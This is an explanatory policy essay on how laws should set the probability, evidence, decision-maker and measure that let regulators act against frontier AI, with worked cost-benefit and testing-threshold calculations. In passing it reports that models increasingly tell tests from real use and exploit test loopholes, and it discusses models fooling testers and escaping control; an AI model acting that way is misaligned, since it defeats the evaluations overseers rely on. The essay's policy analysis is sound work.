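# What probability of harm should let regulators intervene on frontier AI

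## What a trigger for early intervention consists of

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Governments that regulate them must decide when a regulator may intervene, and whether it may do so before anyone has been harmed. The trigger is the condition that must be met before a regulator may use a given power. The measure is what the regulator then does, and it can range in severity from demanding documents to suspending a model.

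Some industries use a numerical trigger. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites this example but concludes that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to depend on that heavily. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the thresholds in use for AI are still mostly either verbal or based on what a model can do rather than how much harm to expect from it.

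### Why the evidence comes late

A model's abilities come from training on very large amounts of data rather than from code written line by line, and the developer finds out afterwards, by testing, what the model can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Testers also find only what they thought to look for. Models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after the model is released.

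Intervening after a model is released may be too late to do much. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Bengio and colleagues note that no one can recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A regulator who learns of the danger a month after release can fine the company or forbid the next model, but can't retrieve the copies. The harm may also be irreversible, as with an epidemic.

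Bengio and colleagues call the regulator's position the "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks entrenching rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. The corresponding mistakes are a false alarm, where the regulator intervenes against a danger that was not real, and a miss, where it fails to intervene against one that was.

False alarms can also do harm, though discussion of AI risk tends to focus on missed dangers. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse catastrophic AI risk, considers the case where a regulator or insurer delays the technology after dramatically overestimating the probability or severity of a catastrophe. The loss could be large, since *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points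 to annual growth in British labour productivity. Holding back one model would forfeit only a fraction of that growth, but a trigger that fires often would forfeit more.

False alarms are also hard to recognise, even afterwards. If the regulator suspends a model and nothing happens, the danger may have been imaginary or the suspension may have worked. So a regulator cannot simply guess at the right trigger and correct it from experience, as it might with a speed limit. With the same evidence, a trigger that is easier to meet produces fewer misses but more false alarms, so reducing both requires better evidence.

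### One suspected model, three triggers

Suppose a company is about to release a model. In tests it answers questions about growing and handling a dangerous virus roughly as well as specialists do. In a small trial, people with no training in biology wrote better plans with the model's help than with an internet search alone. Nobody has checked whether such people could carry out the plans in a laboratory. The regulator asks ten advisers how likely someone is to use the model to make and release the virus within a year. Two refuse to give a figure. The other eight give estimates of one in twenty or less, several of them below one in a thousand.

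The example is invented but plausible. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. They also explain why this doubt is hard to remove. Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive and constrained by law and ethics, and developers sometimes withhold the results as too sensitive. Most evaluations also look at one tool at a time, while a real attacker might combine several. On the evidence available up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether such evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

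Now put three possible laws in front of the regulator.

The first uses the trigger "likely", which requires harm to be more probable than not, or close to it. Even the most worried adviser's estimate is far below that, so the regulator must let the release go ahead.

The second trigger, "plausible", requires evidence of a credible route to harm, whatever the exact probability. There is such a route here, in which the model supplies instructions, a novice follows them, and the virus gets out. Test results support the first step and partly support the second. The regulator may therefore act without settling whether the probability is one in twenty or one in a thousand. But the trigger does not determine how drastic the action should be, since it is met whether the credible route leads to three deaths or three million.

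The third uses the "reasonable worst case", the most severe version of an event that is still probable enough to plan for. The advisers have to rank the versions of the attack. Suppose most of them judge that an outbreak which hospitals contain is probable enough to plan for, but that a pandemic is not. The regulator may then take only the measures that a contained outbreak would justify. If the law set the minimum probability low enough to include a pandemic, the same facts would support much stricter measures.

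On the same evidence, a regulator could be refused permission to intervene, allowed to intervene with no indication of how far, or allowed to intervene to an extent that depends on the minimum threshold set by law.

Officials already discuss AI in terms that would meet one of these tests but not another. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) published the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, at which Burnham, the British prime minister, read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Such an uncertain statement does not establish that harm is likely, but it might well help to establish that harm is plausible if the institute can support it with evidence of how the harm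 would come about.

### The five parts of a trigger

The three words answer only one of the questions that a trigger has to answer. A complete one specifies:

1. the harm that counts;
2. how probable that harm must be;
3. what evidence must show this;
4. who decides;
5. which measure follows.

How easily a trigger is met depends partly on which harm it names. Koessler and colleagues adopt the usual definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. They note that a threshold can express severity either as damage (deaths, injuries, money) or as an event that may lead to damage, such as someone acquiring a biological weapon. Events early in the chain are more probable than the deaths at the end of it, because fewer things have to go wrong for them to happen. In the virus example, it may be quite likely that the model gives a novice substantial help but very unlikely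 that anyone dies as a result. A legislator can therefore make the trigger easier to meet by naming an earlier event, without changing the wording about probability.

A trigger also needs a baseline to compare the harm with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing reliance on marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to some baseline, and finds that developers choose different baselines. The same model may add substantial risk compared with a world without AI, but almost none compared with a world where a rival's model already gives the same answers. Under the second baseline, a series of companies could each point to the previous company's model to argue that their own adds little risk. A statute that refers to "harm caused by the model" without naming a baseline leaves the choice of baseline to be argued later, probably in court.

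The trigger also needs a probability, which must have a unit as well as a value. Aviation risk is measured per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation, another example from Koessler and colleagues, treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year. For AI, it is not obvious whether to count per model, per year of use or across all models on the market, and a risk that looks small for one model may not look small when fifty are available.

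The larger difficulty is that regulators may have no probability to put in the trigger. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. This differs from low probability, where ten advisers might all agree that the chance of an event is one in a thousand. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) finds continuing disagreement over what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The disagreement is sharpest over loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible and others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to differing views about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will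 deploy them. Because these experts picture different futures, rather than applying a shared method to different inputs, an average of their estimates would not represent any of those futures.

This need not be a permanent bar. At a workshop that the AI Security Institute held with the OECD, several participants doubted that AI could have thresholds like those of aviation, because AI systems are new, keep changing and have little history of incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

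The third part of a trigger is the kind of evidence it accepts. A law can require harm that has already happened somewhere, or it can accept laboratory trials with human subjects, tests of the model alone, or expert opinion. Many developers' own policies use capability thresholds, which are limits defined by what a model can do, because testers can check them. In the virus example, the threshold might be "answers laboratory questions as well as a specialist", which the model has crossed. Regulators would still have to infer whether the risk is as large as the law forbids, and that inference is weak if the main obstacle is obtaining materials.

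A rule about evidence must also assign the burden of proof, which determines whether the regulator or the developer loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about frontier AI will usually be inconclusive. The small trial with novices would not be enough to keep the model off the market if the regulator carried the burden, but it would be enough if the developer did, because the developer could not show that the danger is absent. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger were voluntarily acting as if they carried the burden.

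Who bears the burden of proof can determine whether a finding matters. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute said in November 2026 that there was no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems. That statement does little to help a regulator prove danger, but it would make it hard for a developer to prove safety. Developers also hold most of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private, so a law that places the burden on the regulator without a right to see the developer's tests requires proof from the party least able to supply it.

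Someone then has to decide whether the facts meet the test, and so far that has mostly been the companies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them promised to set out thresholds, of their own choosing, at which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is too much, and they warn that risk thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. That incentive is strongest when the company that wants to release the model also estimates its risk. Participants in the OECD workshop said that deciding how safe is safe enough is a value judgement, which a precise-looking threshold can hide. A technical agency is well placed to estimate whether a novice could grow the virus, but it has no special authority on how much of that risk the public should bear.

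The last part is the measure the regulator takes when a model crosses the threshold. The same workshop left this open, although the answer affects where the threshold ought to be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary and recommends working backwards from the policy's intended outcome. If the intended outcome is that the regulator knows more, the measure is a demand for test results. A false alarm then wastes some staff time, so weak evidence should be enough. If the intended outcome is that nobody can download the model, a false alarm does far more harm, but the effects of a miss could be permanent.

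### Why the probability word does not settle how cautious a law is

The parts of a trigger are separate, so a legislator can make one strict (hard for the regulator to meet) and another lax. Two imaginary statutes, both applied to the virus example, illustrate this.

| Part | Statute A | Statute B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | At least 1,000 deaths | Substantial help to a novice in making a pathogen |
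| Probability | Plausible | Likely |
| Evidence | Regulator must produce a completed laboratory trial | Tests of the model suffice; developer must rebut them |
| Who decides | A court, on a minister's request | The regulator |
| Measure | Demand for documents | Suspension of release |

Statute A uses the more cautious word, "plausible", but on these facts the government can stop the release only under Statute B, which uses "likely". Someone who compared only the second row would therefore rank the two statutes in the wrong order. Under Statute A, the minister has nothing to bring to court and cannot obtain even the documents, because no one has run the laboratory trial. Under Statute B, the regulator suspends the release, because the tests and the small trial suggest that the model probably does give novices substantial help and the developer has no study that shows otherwise.

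In 2018 Google promised not to design or deploy AI applications that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Koessler and colleagues class this as a very vague risk threshold. The word "overall" may matter more than "likely", because it lets the company itself weigh benefits against harms before deciding whether any harm has occurred.

Britain still lacks most parts of such a trigger. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026 (HC 689) found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps. The first is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds are undefined, which leaves a trigger without a specified harm or probability. The committee also found gaps in evidence, since the state has no statutory right of access to models and no one independently verifies developers' safety claims. Another gap is the lack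 of a power to restrict or halt deployment, so even a well-drafted trigger could not set off a strong measure. The committee did say who should decide which risks society accepts. It held that this must be the Government, accountable to Parliament.

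## What "likely", "plausible" and "reasonable worst case" mean in numbers

Several official bodies have published scales that assign numerical ranges to probability words. A legislator who wants "likely" to have a definite meaning could adopt one, but the scales differ.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors a scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). American intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, a directive set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) by ODNI, the office that oversees them. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

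| Position on the scale | IPCC | US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above "likely" | Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| "Likely" | 66–100% | 55–80% | About 55–75% |
| Near even | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% |
| "Unlikely" | 0–33% | 20–45% | About 25–35% |
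| Lowest term | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |

A harm with a probability of 60% is likely by either intelligence standard but not by the IPCC's. Other bodies define "likely" differently, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO.

The upper limits would also cause problems in a statute. On the IPCC scale, "likely" runs to 100%, so anything very likely is also likely. The American range stops at 80%. That suits an analyst choosing the best word, but a statute that used the range as a trigger would not cover a harm with a probability of 90%. A drafter who borrowed the American figures would have to write "at least 55%".

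"Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead. It sounds like a modest requirement, and someone might well use it as a formal synonym for "plausible", but on the British yardstick it means a probability just below 50%. In the virus example, the most worried adviser's estimate of one in twenty counts only as a "remote chance", as would one in a million. These scales make fine distinctions around the middle and almost none at the bottom, where many estimates of catastrophic risk lie.

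### How readers understand the words

An official definition helps only if people use it. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey that Budescu and his colleagues ran in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they estimated the probability that the report's authors meant, and gave a lower and an upper bound. One group could consult the IPCC's table translating the terms into numbers, while the other saw the numerical range next to the term in each sentence.

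In every sample, readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu was a professor, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, but the official range starts at 90%. Printing the range beside the word brought answers closer to the official meaning and made them more alike across languages. Budescu also redrew the ranges to fit ordinary usage, which raised the share of answers that matched the definition from 26% to about 40% in the British and Australian samples.

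Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment on the American intelligence scale with 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats: with no numbers, with a link to the table, with a pop-up showing the range, or with the range in brackets after the word. The researchers measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32% with no numbers and 66% with brackets. The link and the pop-up barely helped, at 39% and 40%, and fewer than half of those who had the link clicked on it.

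The overlap measure penalised readers for giving a narrower range than the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, pointed out that a reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% would score only 60%, even though that range falls entirely within the official 55–80%. When they rescored the answers without this penalty, the averages rose to 51% for words alone and 82% for words with the numbers in brackets. The original scores therefore understated how well readers understood the words, but readers still did better when the numbers were printed.

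Readers disagreed most about the words for low probabilities. The standard deviation of their best estimates, a measure of spread, was 13 percentage points for "likely" and about 21 for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Even the average for "likely" depends on the setting. It was 73% among these readers but 54% in a separate study of IPCC wording cited by Wintle and colleagues. A further complication for AI, raised by Mastrandrea and colleagues, is that readers may interpret a probability word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be.

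None of these participants was a judge or a regulator, and a court would presumably consult a statute's definitions more diligently than volunteers follow a link to them. But ministers, company staff and journalists will also have to apply or explain the trigger. A simple precaution is to put the number next to the probability word in the sentence that grants the power.

### Why "plausible" has no number

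"Plausible" is not a term on any of the three scales. It also wasn't among the 41 expressions in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a decades-old survey of 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers that the CIA released in 1994, though some similar expressions were. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents chose a figure within ten points of the most common answer. "Likely" easily met that threshold, with 83% of analysts choosing figures between 60% and 80%. "Possibly" did not, with answers spread mainly from 10% to 80%, and "serious possibility" did worse, with answers ranging from 25% to 95%.

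Officials use "plausible" to mean that a hypothesis has enough support to deserve examination, not that it has a particular probability. ODNI tells analysts to assess "plausible alternative hypotheses", particularly where improbable events could have large effects, so a hypothesis can be both plausible and improbable.

All three bodies have a separate vocabulary for that kind of support. The IPCC rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, and combines the two into a level of confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their sources, their reasoning and how fast the situation is changing. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse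 the two.

A regulator that keeps the two vocabularies separate can still record the views of the two advisers in the virus example who refused to give a figure. It can record them as limited evidence or low agreement. Entering them as 50% would be a mistake, and the IPCC guidance specifically rules out using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

If "plausible" is a standard of evidence, legislators have to specify what the evidence must show. Britain's method for assessing national emergencies offers a model. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published internal instructions from an earlier round of that assessment, which let a risk qualify under "Likelihood/Plausibility" in either of two ways. Officials could show a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year. For a deliberate attack, they could instead skip the probability estimate and show credible evidence that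 someone had both the intent and the capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable to it.

This version of "plausible" is stricter than it first appears. In the virus example, the tests and the small trial are evidence about capability, but nobody has shown the regulator a person or group that wants to release a virus. The regulator would have to look for one, probably with help from the intelligence services, if a statute copied the British wording, but not if it required only a credible route to harm.

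### How Britain builds a reasonable worst case

The assessment is classified, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the latest public version. The internal instructions describe how officials arrived at each entry.

A department first proposes a risk and supplies its sources. The risk must be serious enough to count as a civil emergency or a threat to national security, and it must pass the test of likelihood or plausibility. If it falls short, officials may set it aside for later review. One permitted reason is that there is "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". This rule would be awkward for AI, since a danger could stay off the list because the system's developer had not published any tests. Another permitted reason is a probability below 1 in 100,000. The instructions convert this to 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%, a hundred times higher,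 so the numbers in a legal test would need to be checked for similar errors.

The department then writes the reasonable worst case, which must be a "challenging yet plausible" version of the event based on intelligence, data or historical precedent. Every risk gets one so that officials do not compare the best case of one danger with the worst case of another. Groups of outside and government experts review the scenarios that affect the most departments. The department settles the scenario before estimating its likelihood and scoring its effects, including deaths, economic cost and disruption to essential services. Officials plot the results on a grid, which helps them decide whether a risk needs its own plan or general preparations are enough.

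The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The bands cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts because those threats change faster. The register has more detail at the low end of the range, the opposite of the intelligence scales. Four of the register's five bands lie at or below 25%, and every harm an analyst would call likely falls into the top band.

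The terms are also inconsistent. The guide gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X", a "high" likelihood of 5–25% over five years, or between 1% and 6% a year if spread evenly. British intelligence analysts would call most of the five-year range "highly unlikely" or "unlikely". The guide also defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". "Highly unlikely" cannot have its yardstick meaning of 10–20% here, because the register includes many risks far less probable than that.

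A statute that uses "reasonable worst case" therefore needs to state its minimum probability as a number. In the virus example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone releases the virus, and 1 release in 50 becomes a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic is then 1 in 50,000 a year. A minimum of 1 in 100,000, as in the British entry test, would require the regulator to plan for a pandemic. A minimum of 1 in 10,000 would require it to plan only for the contained outbreak.

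### A planning scenario is not a forecast

The disease X scenario assumes that half the population falls ill. Officials put the chance of this at no more than one in four over five years, so they expected that it would probably not happen. Out of context, the scenario reads like a prediction, and a government that prepared for it would look foolish if 5% fell ill. The public health agency UKHSA warns that its own scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

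People can also mistake the scenario for an upper limit. According to the guide, the share who fall ill could exceed 50%, depending on the pathogen. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* reports that Britain's 2020 scenario was for pandemic influenza, but Covid was not influenza and killed many more people than planners had anticipated. The digest also objects that officials based the scenario on what it was reasonable for the health service to plan for. If so, they let the available response determine the size of the danger, rather than the reverse. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by choosing a worst case because its existing powers can handle it.

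The register has since moved to a generic pandemic, so the scenario doesn't depend on predicting the pathogen. The equivalent for AI would be a scenario defined by its consequences, such as an attack that disables hospitals for a week, rather than by a particular model or method. The law should also refer to an event "at least as severe as" the scenario, because the exact scenario is always less likely than something that bad or worse, and a developer could exploit the difference.

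There is no official worst case for AI itself. The 2026 guide classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic (continuous, long-term) risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK government assesses these risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, so AI gets no likelihood band or impact score of its own. It enters the register indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks make sudden emergencies worse. The guide's example is that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier to launch.

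In February 2026 a parliamentary question raised the possibility of including loss-of-control scenarios in the next register. A Cabinet Office minister replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That category suits a gradual change in the labour market better than a sudden loss of control over a system, which would be a discrete emergency, like a power cut. But the earlier internal instructions allowed a worst case for chronic risks, written as an increase in the risk over a stated period, so the classification need not prevent officials from writing one for AI.

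### Why the three triggers do not form a single scale

"Likely", "plausible" and "reasonable worst case" do not form a scale from the hardest trigger to meet to the easiest, because a harm could meet a "likely" trigger without meeting a "plausible" one. For example, an experienced adviser might put the chance that a new model escapes its developer's control at 60% without being able to describe how it would happen. An analyst could report that as likely, with low confidence. It would meet a "likely" trigger if the law accepted expert opinion, but not a "plausible" trigger that required evidence of how the harm would happen.

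The reasonable worst case concerns severity, so it does not belong on the ranking either. A model that helps people write fraudulent emails may be almost certain to cause harm, with plenty of evidence of how, but its worst case may be too mild to justify taking it off the market.

"Likely" sets a probability, "plausible" sets a standard of evidence, and "reasonable worst case" sets a severity to plan for. Replacing "likely" with "plausible" in a bill lowers the bar and also changes what the regulator has to prove. A standard can combine severity and plausibility, as when bank supervisors test banks against "severe but plausible" conditions. "Imminent", which appears in some AI bills, adds a requirement about timing.

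## Calculating the probability at which intervention is worth its cost

A regulator cannot tell from any of the three words how probable a harm must be before a particular measure is worth taking. That probability depends on what the measure costs and how much harm it would prevent. Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill, and regulators can use their method with little change.

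Let p be the probability that the harm happens if the regulator does nothing, and L the loss if it does. Let e be the share of that loss which the measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure, which society pays whether or not the danger was real. The expected benefit of the measure is p × e × L, so it is worth taking when

p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical equivalent as the harm of the treatment divided by the product of its efficacy and the severity of the disease.

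Suppose that suspending a model for 90 days costs $200 million, mostly in benefits that users go without, and averts 80% of the harm. If the harm is $1 billion, the suspension would avert $800 million, and the break-even probability is 200/800, or 25%. If the harm is $100 billion, it is 200/80,000, or 0.25%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which implies $10 million per death. At that rate, a harm consisting only of deaths would reach $1 billion at 100 deaths and $100 billion at 10,000.

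By the same formula, "likely" is a sensible trigger when a measure costs half as much as the loss it would avert, because the break-even probability is then 50%. For a $200 million suspension, that loss would be only $400 million. If the harm is $100 billion, a regulator that has to wait for a 50% probability must tolerate risks up to 200 times the break-even probability.

The share averted, e, is easy to overlook. If a rival's model gives the same answers, a suspension might avert 10% of the loss instead of 80%. The break-even probability then rises to 2% for the $100 billion harm and 200% for the $1 billion harm, so suspension would not be worth its cost even if the $1 billion harm were certain.

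Nobody has measured e for frontier AI, so researchers use scenarios. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the scenario, this regime cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, or from 25% to 10% in a milder version. That makes e about 47% in the first case and 60% in the second, although the regime reduces the underlying hazard by the same proportion in both. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why it is risky to reuse a value of e from a case where p was very different.

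### Matching the probability to the period and the loss

The probability p must refer to the period that the order covers, whatever method regulators use to estimate it for a particular model. Advisers tend to give annual figures, but a suspension may last only 90 days. If the chance of harm is 5% a year, spread evenly, the chance in 90 days is 1 − 0.95^(90/365), or about 1.3%.

Converting an annual probability to the length of the suspension can reverse a decision. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of the $100 billion harm at 0.5% a year. That is above the break-even probability of 0.25%, but the chance of the harm occurring during the 90-day suspension is only about 0.12%, so the suspension is not worth its cost. Comparing the full year's risk with the cost of a 90-day suspension would overstate the benefit about fourfold.

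Some measures have effects that outlast them. If the developer uses the 90-day suspension to repair a safeguard, the suspension also averts harm in later months, so p should cover the whole period in which the repair makes a difference. Blocking the release of a model's weights also calls for a longer period, since someone could misuse a downloaded copy years later.

The probability and the loss must also describe the same event. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model helps novices and, if it does, a 1 in 500 chance that someone uses it to cause a $100 billion epidemic during the suspension period. The regulator can enter p as 0.1% and L as $100 billion, or p as 50% and L as $200 million, the expected loss if the model helps. Either way, the expected loss is $100 million, of which the suspension averts $80 million, so it is not worth its $200 million cost.

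Combining 50% with $100 billion would overstate the benefit by a factor of 500, and combining 0.1% with $200 million would understate it by the same factor. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar error in medicine, where the chance of a bad outcome can be counted twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the value of treatment.

### When to test before suspending

Instead of suspending a model or doing nothing, a regulator can often test it and suspend it only if the result is positive. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease to guide doctors facing the same choice. A doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between, treating only if the result is positive. Böttcher and Felder (2025) give formulas for the thresholds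 that include the cost of the test in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*.

This calculation uses the probability that the model is dangerous, p, and the expected loss if it is, L, because a test can show whether a model helps novices but not whether anyone will misuse it. Suppose the test costs $2 million, detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

Start with the $1 billion loss. If the danger is real, suspension averts $800 million at a cost of $200 million, for a net gain of $600 million. If it is not, suspension loses $200 million. The expected values, in millions of dollars, are:

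- do nothing: 0
- suspend at once: 600p − 200(1 − p) = 800p − 200
- test first: 0.8 × 600p − 0.05 × 200(1 − p) − 2 = 490p − 12

Testing is better than doing nothing when 490p > 12, or when p is above about 2.4%. Suspending at once is better than testing when 800p − 200 > 490p − 12, or when p is above 188/310, about 61%. If the loss is $100 billion, the net gain from a justified suspension is $79.8 billion, and the same calculation gives thresholds of about 0.02% and 1.2%.

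| | $1 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability if no test is available | 25% | 0.25% |
| Do nothing | Below 2.4% | Below 0.02% |
| Test, then suspend if positive | 2.4% to 61% | 0.02% to 1.2% |
| Suspend at once | Above 61% | Above 1.2% |

A test is worth running only if its result could change the regulator's decision, and this determines the thresholds. With the $1 billion loss and a starting probability of 2.4%, a positive result raises the probability to about 29%, just enough to justify suspension. With a starting probability of 61%, a negative result lowers it to roughly 25%, where the regulator would be nearly indifferent about suspending. If the starting probability were above 61%, the regulator would suspend regardless of the result.

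The test is most valuable at the break-even probability of 25%, where suspending at once and doing nothing both have an expected value of zero, while testing first is worth about $110 million. A law that allows suspension but does not let the regulator order a test therefore wastes the most money when suspending and doing nothing are closest in expected value.

These calculations assume that no harm occurs during the test. If a tenth of the avertable loss would occur before the result came in, the threshold for immediate suspension in the $100 billion case would fall from 1.2% to about 0.8%. The regulator could instead delay the release until the test is finished, but the cost of the delay would then be part of the cost of testing. If suspending the model for 90 days costs $200 million, a ten-day delay costs about $22 million. In the $1 billion case, adding this cost narrows the range of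 probabilities in which testing is the best option to between about 7% and 53%.

If the test caught only half of real dangers, the threshold for immediate suspension in the $100 billion case would drop to about 0.5%. Suspending a model without testing it first is therefore easier to justify if the model can fool its testers.

### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

The formulas so far leave out whether a decision can be undone. In 1974 the economists Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, showed why that matters. The OECD's chapter on their idea, *Quasi-option value*, uses the example of a forest that someone could clear for crops. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest is uncertain because it might contain useful genetic information. The owner can clear a preserved forest next year but can't restore a cleared one. Comparing only clearing now with preserving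 forever leaves out the option of waiting to find out what the forest is worth. Quasi-option value is the gain in expected value from having that option.

Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring $1 billion in benefits if the model is safe and a net loss of $10 billion if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 5%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × $1 billion − 0.05 × $10 billion, or $450 million, so a regulator choosing only between release and a permanent ban would allow it. But suppose a 90-day delay would reveal whether the model is safe and reduce the benefits of a safe model by $200 million. The regulator could then allow release only if the model was safe, for an expected value of 0.95 × $800 million, or $760 million. The delay is therefore worth $310 million more than immediate release, even though immediate release has a positive expected value.

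A temporary hold that gives regulators the option to learn more beats release if the probability of danger is above about 2%. Without that option, a permanent ban would beat release only if the probability were above about 9%.

The result depends on learning something during the 90 days. If nothing were learned and the release then went ahead, the expected value would be $260 million, less than from releasing at once. The result also depends on the release being irreversible. If the company kept the model on its own servers, it could release it now and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. If only a tenth of the harm occurred before the withdrawal, releasing now would be worth $900 million, more than waiting.

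Suspension can also have irreversible costs, for example if a small developer loses its funding and closes. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where society can't recover money spent on cutting emissions and can't reverse the warming. The value of waiting may also be modest. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, this value supported more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

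#### Whether expected research justifies acting early

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) found that when damage builds up with use, as with a pollutant, expecting to know more later justifies stricter regulation today only under quite restrictive conditions. Better information later has two opposing effects on how much of the product people should use now. They will be able to manage the danger more efficiently, which is a reason to use more today. But they may also learn that the danger is severe, and prudent people use less now to prepare for that.

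In the cases that Gollier and colleagues could solve, caution is the better choice only if "absolute prudence" is more than twice "absolute risk aversion". If v is the utility of consumption, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is −v‴/v″. In a standard version, where relative risk aversion is a constant γ, these equal γ/c and (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition does little to settle whether caution is better.

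Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution when the condition holds. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, better information lowered the best level of use today from 10 units to 4. The best level fell below 2 if society could not reduce the stock of pollutant faster than it decayed naturally. With γ at 2, irreversibility and prudence had opposite effects, and better information sometimes raised today's use and sometimes lowered it.

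Publishing weights is a single step, like clearing the forest, so the argument for waiting applies fairly directly. Fraud that grows with the use of a hosted model is more like the pollutant, and the prospect of more research would not be a good enough reason for a regulator to act early.

#### Learning from use

If regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI, faster adoption can be better because it reveals the harms sooner, according to *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible. However, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a society that learns about the risks over time and found that gradual adoption was best.

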